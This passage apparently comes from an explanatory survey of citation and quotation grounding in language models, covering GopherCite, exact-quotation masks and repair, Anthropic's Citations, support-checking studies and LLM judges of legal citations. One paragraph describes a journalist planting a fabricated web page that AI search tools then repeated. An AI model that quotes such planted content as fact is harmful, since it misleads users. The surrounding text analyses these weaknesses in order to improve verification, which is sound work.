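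GopherCite also used these scores to decide when to abstain, replying "I don't know" if even its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted 70 percent of the factual questions, about 90 percent of its answers were plausible and supported. For every hundred questions, that is 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, compared with 80 and 20 when it answered every question. Abstaining therefore avoided 13 bad answers but lost 17 good ones. On the requests for explanations, where it made more mistakes, abstaining avoided about 19 bad answers per hundred and lost 11 good ones.

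Menick and colleagues also tested their model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3 percent of the answers plausible and supported. In a separate test, raters compared the same answers with the dataset's correct and incorrect ones and found only 22.4 percent truthful, so more than 60 percent of the plausible and supported answers were not truthful. The original Gopher was truthful more often, at 31.0 percent, perhaps partly because it gave more uninformative replies, and the test counts replies like "I have no comment" as truthful.

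Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation favours such answers. If no page states that the drink can't make wings grow, the model has no quotation to support the true answer.

### Guaranteed pointers

A program can also make a quotation exact after the model has written it. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared three ways of getting a document number and an exact passage after every claim. The first used a prompt instruction, and the second used a mask, with up to three retries if the output broke the required structure. In the third, the model wrote its quotation freely and a program replaced it with the most similar passage in the cited document.

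The tests covered two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, on three sets of questions and measured how well the quotations matched reference evidence. Averaged over the six combinations, F1 was 13.6 with the prompt alone, 29.6 with the mask and 34.6 with the repair. The repair beat the mask in all six, possibly because a mask commits the model to whatever passage it starts copying, while the repair can use the whole attempted quotation to find the right place. Even the best score is low. The quotations often came from the wrong part of the document, or the model cited too few documents.

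Commercial citation features use a program, rather than the model, to copy quotations. Anthropic's service splits each document into sentences, the model outputs the locations of the sentences it cites, and a program copies the text from there. Simon Willison, a software developer, connects this feature to an earlier pattern that Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting, in which code copies the quotations. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed that every citation contains a valid pointer to one of the supplied documents, meaning that the passage exists at that place. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the passage supports the claim next to it.

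Anthropic's service also doesn't require every claim to have a citation. In May, the service rejected requests that combined citations with an enforced schema. For data extraction, Anthropic now suggests that developers ask for one line per field and convert the lines into records themselves. Developers also have to check that each field has a value and a citation, because the service guarantees neither.

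### Genuine quotations beside unsupported claims

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested separately whether models' quotations were exact and whether they were sufficient to support the models' claims. They gave fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with sections of four clinical guidelines. They prompted the models to give a short exact quotation after each claim, without using a mask to enforce exact copying. A program checked whether each quotation occurred in the cited section, ignoring differences in formatting. Another model then judged whether the quotations that passed supported every point of the claim.

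| Share of all claims (%) | With a genuine quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 30.9 |

A mask could raise the figures in the first column, but most of these models have almost no room to improve there. Nearly all of Opus 5's quotations were real, but they fully supported only slightly more than a third of its claims (about 43 percent in two repeat runs).

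Most of the shortfall came from details that weren't in the quotations. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation recommended the aspirin but didn't mention when to start. Less often, a claim turned a weak recommendation into a strong one or applied it to too many patients. Opus 5 also wrote long sentences, which need more evidence, but it scored below GPT-5.4 on short ones too.

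These claims could still be true, because many of the quotations were too short to cover every detail. When a model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, it found exact text for most of the missing details, and the share of supported claims rose from 37.1 to 85.1 percent. The stricter prompt, which required a passage supporting every point instead of a short passage, helped all the models in the table.

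### A quotation without its "no"

Suppose a source says, "The trial found no evidence that the drug reduces mortality." A model writes the claim "The drug reduces mortality" and has to add a quotation. It could choose any of these:

| Quotation | Exact? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "the drug reduces mortality" | yes | the drug works |
| "evidence that the drug reduces mortality" | yes | there is evidence that it works |
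| "The trial found … evidence that the drug reduces mortality" | yes, on both sides of the gap | the trial showed that it works |
| the whole sentence | yes | the claim has no support |

The sentence contains seven unbroken phrases that end with "the drug reduces mortality", three of which leave out "no". A mask like GopherCite's permits all seven because it only compares characters.

Simple extra rules don't catch the problem. Yeginbergen and colleagues require quotations of at least 20 characters, but "the drug reduces mortality" has 26. The third quotation would pass the check in *Verifiable by Construction*, which accepts an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appear in the source in the same order.

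A check based on shared words does even worse. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a system for auditing the actions of AI agents that counts a claim as supported if the whole claim, or at least half of its words, occurs in the quoted text. All four words of "The drug reduces mortality" occur in the full sentence, so this rule would accept the claim even when the quotation includes "no evidence".

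A person or model that sees only the claim and the shortened quotation can't detect the error either. GopherCite's raters saw the quotation and the page title, and the judge in *Verifiable by Construction* saw the question, the claim and the quotations. Both would have good reason to call this claim supported, so the measured support rates could include some claims whose quotations mean the opposite in context.

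Citing whole sentences, as Anthropic's feature does for ordinary documents, would restore the missing "no". But a whole sentence can also mislead when quoted alone, as the second one here would: "The manufacturer made one claim. The drug reduces mortality. The trial found no evidence for it." *CoVer* (2026), a method for checking claims, tells its verifier to reject evidence that merely quotes a claim or rumour. The verifier would need to read the neighbouring sentences to apply that rule here.

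### Sources that are wrong, missing or planted

Even when a quotation is given in full context, its source may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues note that an outdated guideline can support a claim that is no longer accurate. A source can also be one-sided. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it.

The search may also miss the right passage. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the search returned the guideline section that the question was based on 91.9 percent of the time. Another section might have answered some of the remaining questions, but a model without a suitable passage has to decline to answer or quote something else. Some true claims aren't supported by any single passage. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a system would need the occupations of all the presidents.

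The free text around a citation can be wrong as well. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that extracts the legal citations from court judgments, removes any that the model invented, and explains what each remaining citation was for. Annotators found about one in five of these explanations unfaithful to the judge's use of the citation. A model can also leave a claim without a citation, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did for a quarter of its claims about the guidelines.

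Finally, someone can plant false text for a model to quote. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. According to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026), the page took 20 minutes to write, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools soon repeated its contents. A mask would let a model copy such a page exactly. GopherCite had no defence against this either, because it passed search results to the model regardless of their source.

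### Checking support separately

A check of support tests whether the passage, read in context, establishes the whole claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) combines such a check with exact matching. Code first discards any quotation that doesn't occur in the cited passage. A model acting as auditor then decides whether the remaining quotations show the claim to be true or false. It must also confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. This could catch the missing "no" and the unsupported "12 weeks", but the confirmation is only as reliable as the auditor. A planted page would still pass, since its text supports the claim.

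*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measured how often models miss unsupported citations. The test took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and replaced either the case or only the page number. Thirteen models, one of them at two reasoning settings, read the cited text and decided whether it supported the point. They caught 93 to 100 percent of the substituted cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs, often accepting a page because it was on the same topic. The labels are imperfect because some substituted pages may also support the point. Legal analysts agreed with the labels 84 to 88 percent of the time.

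Models that caught more errors also tended to reject more valid citations. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6 percent of the wrong pages but rejected 34.9 percent of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4.1 percent of the valid citations but caught 36.5 percent of the wrong pages. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page raised both the rate of errors caught and the rate of valid citations rejected.

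False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 59.8 percent of such errors and rejected 13.1 percent of valid citations, so it would flag about 60 wrong citations and 118 valid ones, and miss the other 40 wrong ones. A lawyer checking the flagged citations would find a real error in about one of every three.

The judge in *Verifiable by Construction*, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had an easier task, and its ratings matched those of two human annotators on 91 and 89 percent of 70 examples. Both annotators accepted all 30 claims that it had rated fully supported. They disagreed with it more often on claims it had rated only partially supported, so it was slightly too strict. The choice of judge still changes the result. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 76.9 percent of GPT-5.4's quoted claims as fully supported by the quotations,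 while Grok 4.3 rated 64.1 percent that way. Judges also disagreed in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research questions. One rated 15.9 percent of the real papers that models cited as not supporting the claim, and the other rated 10.6 percent that way.
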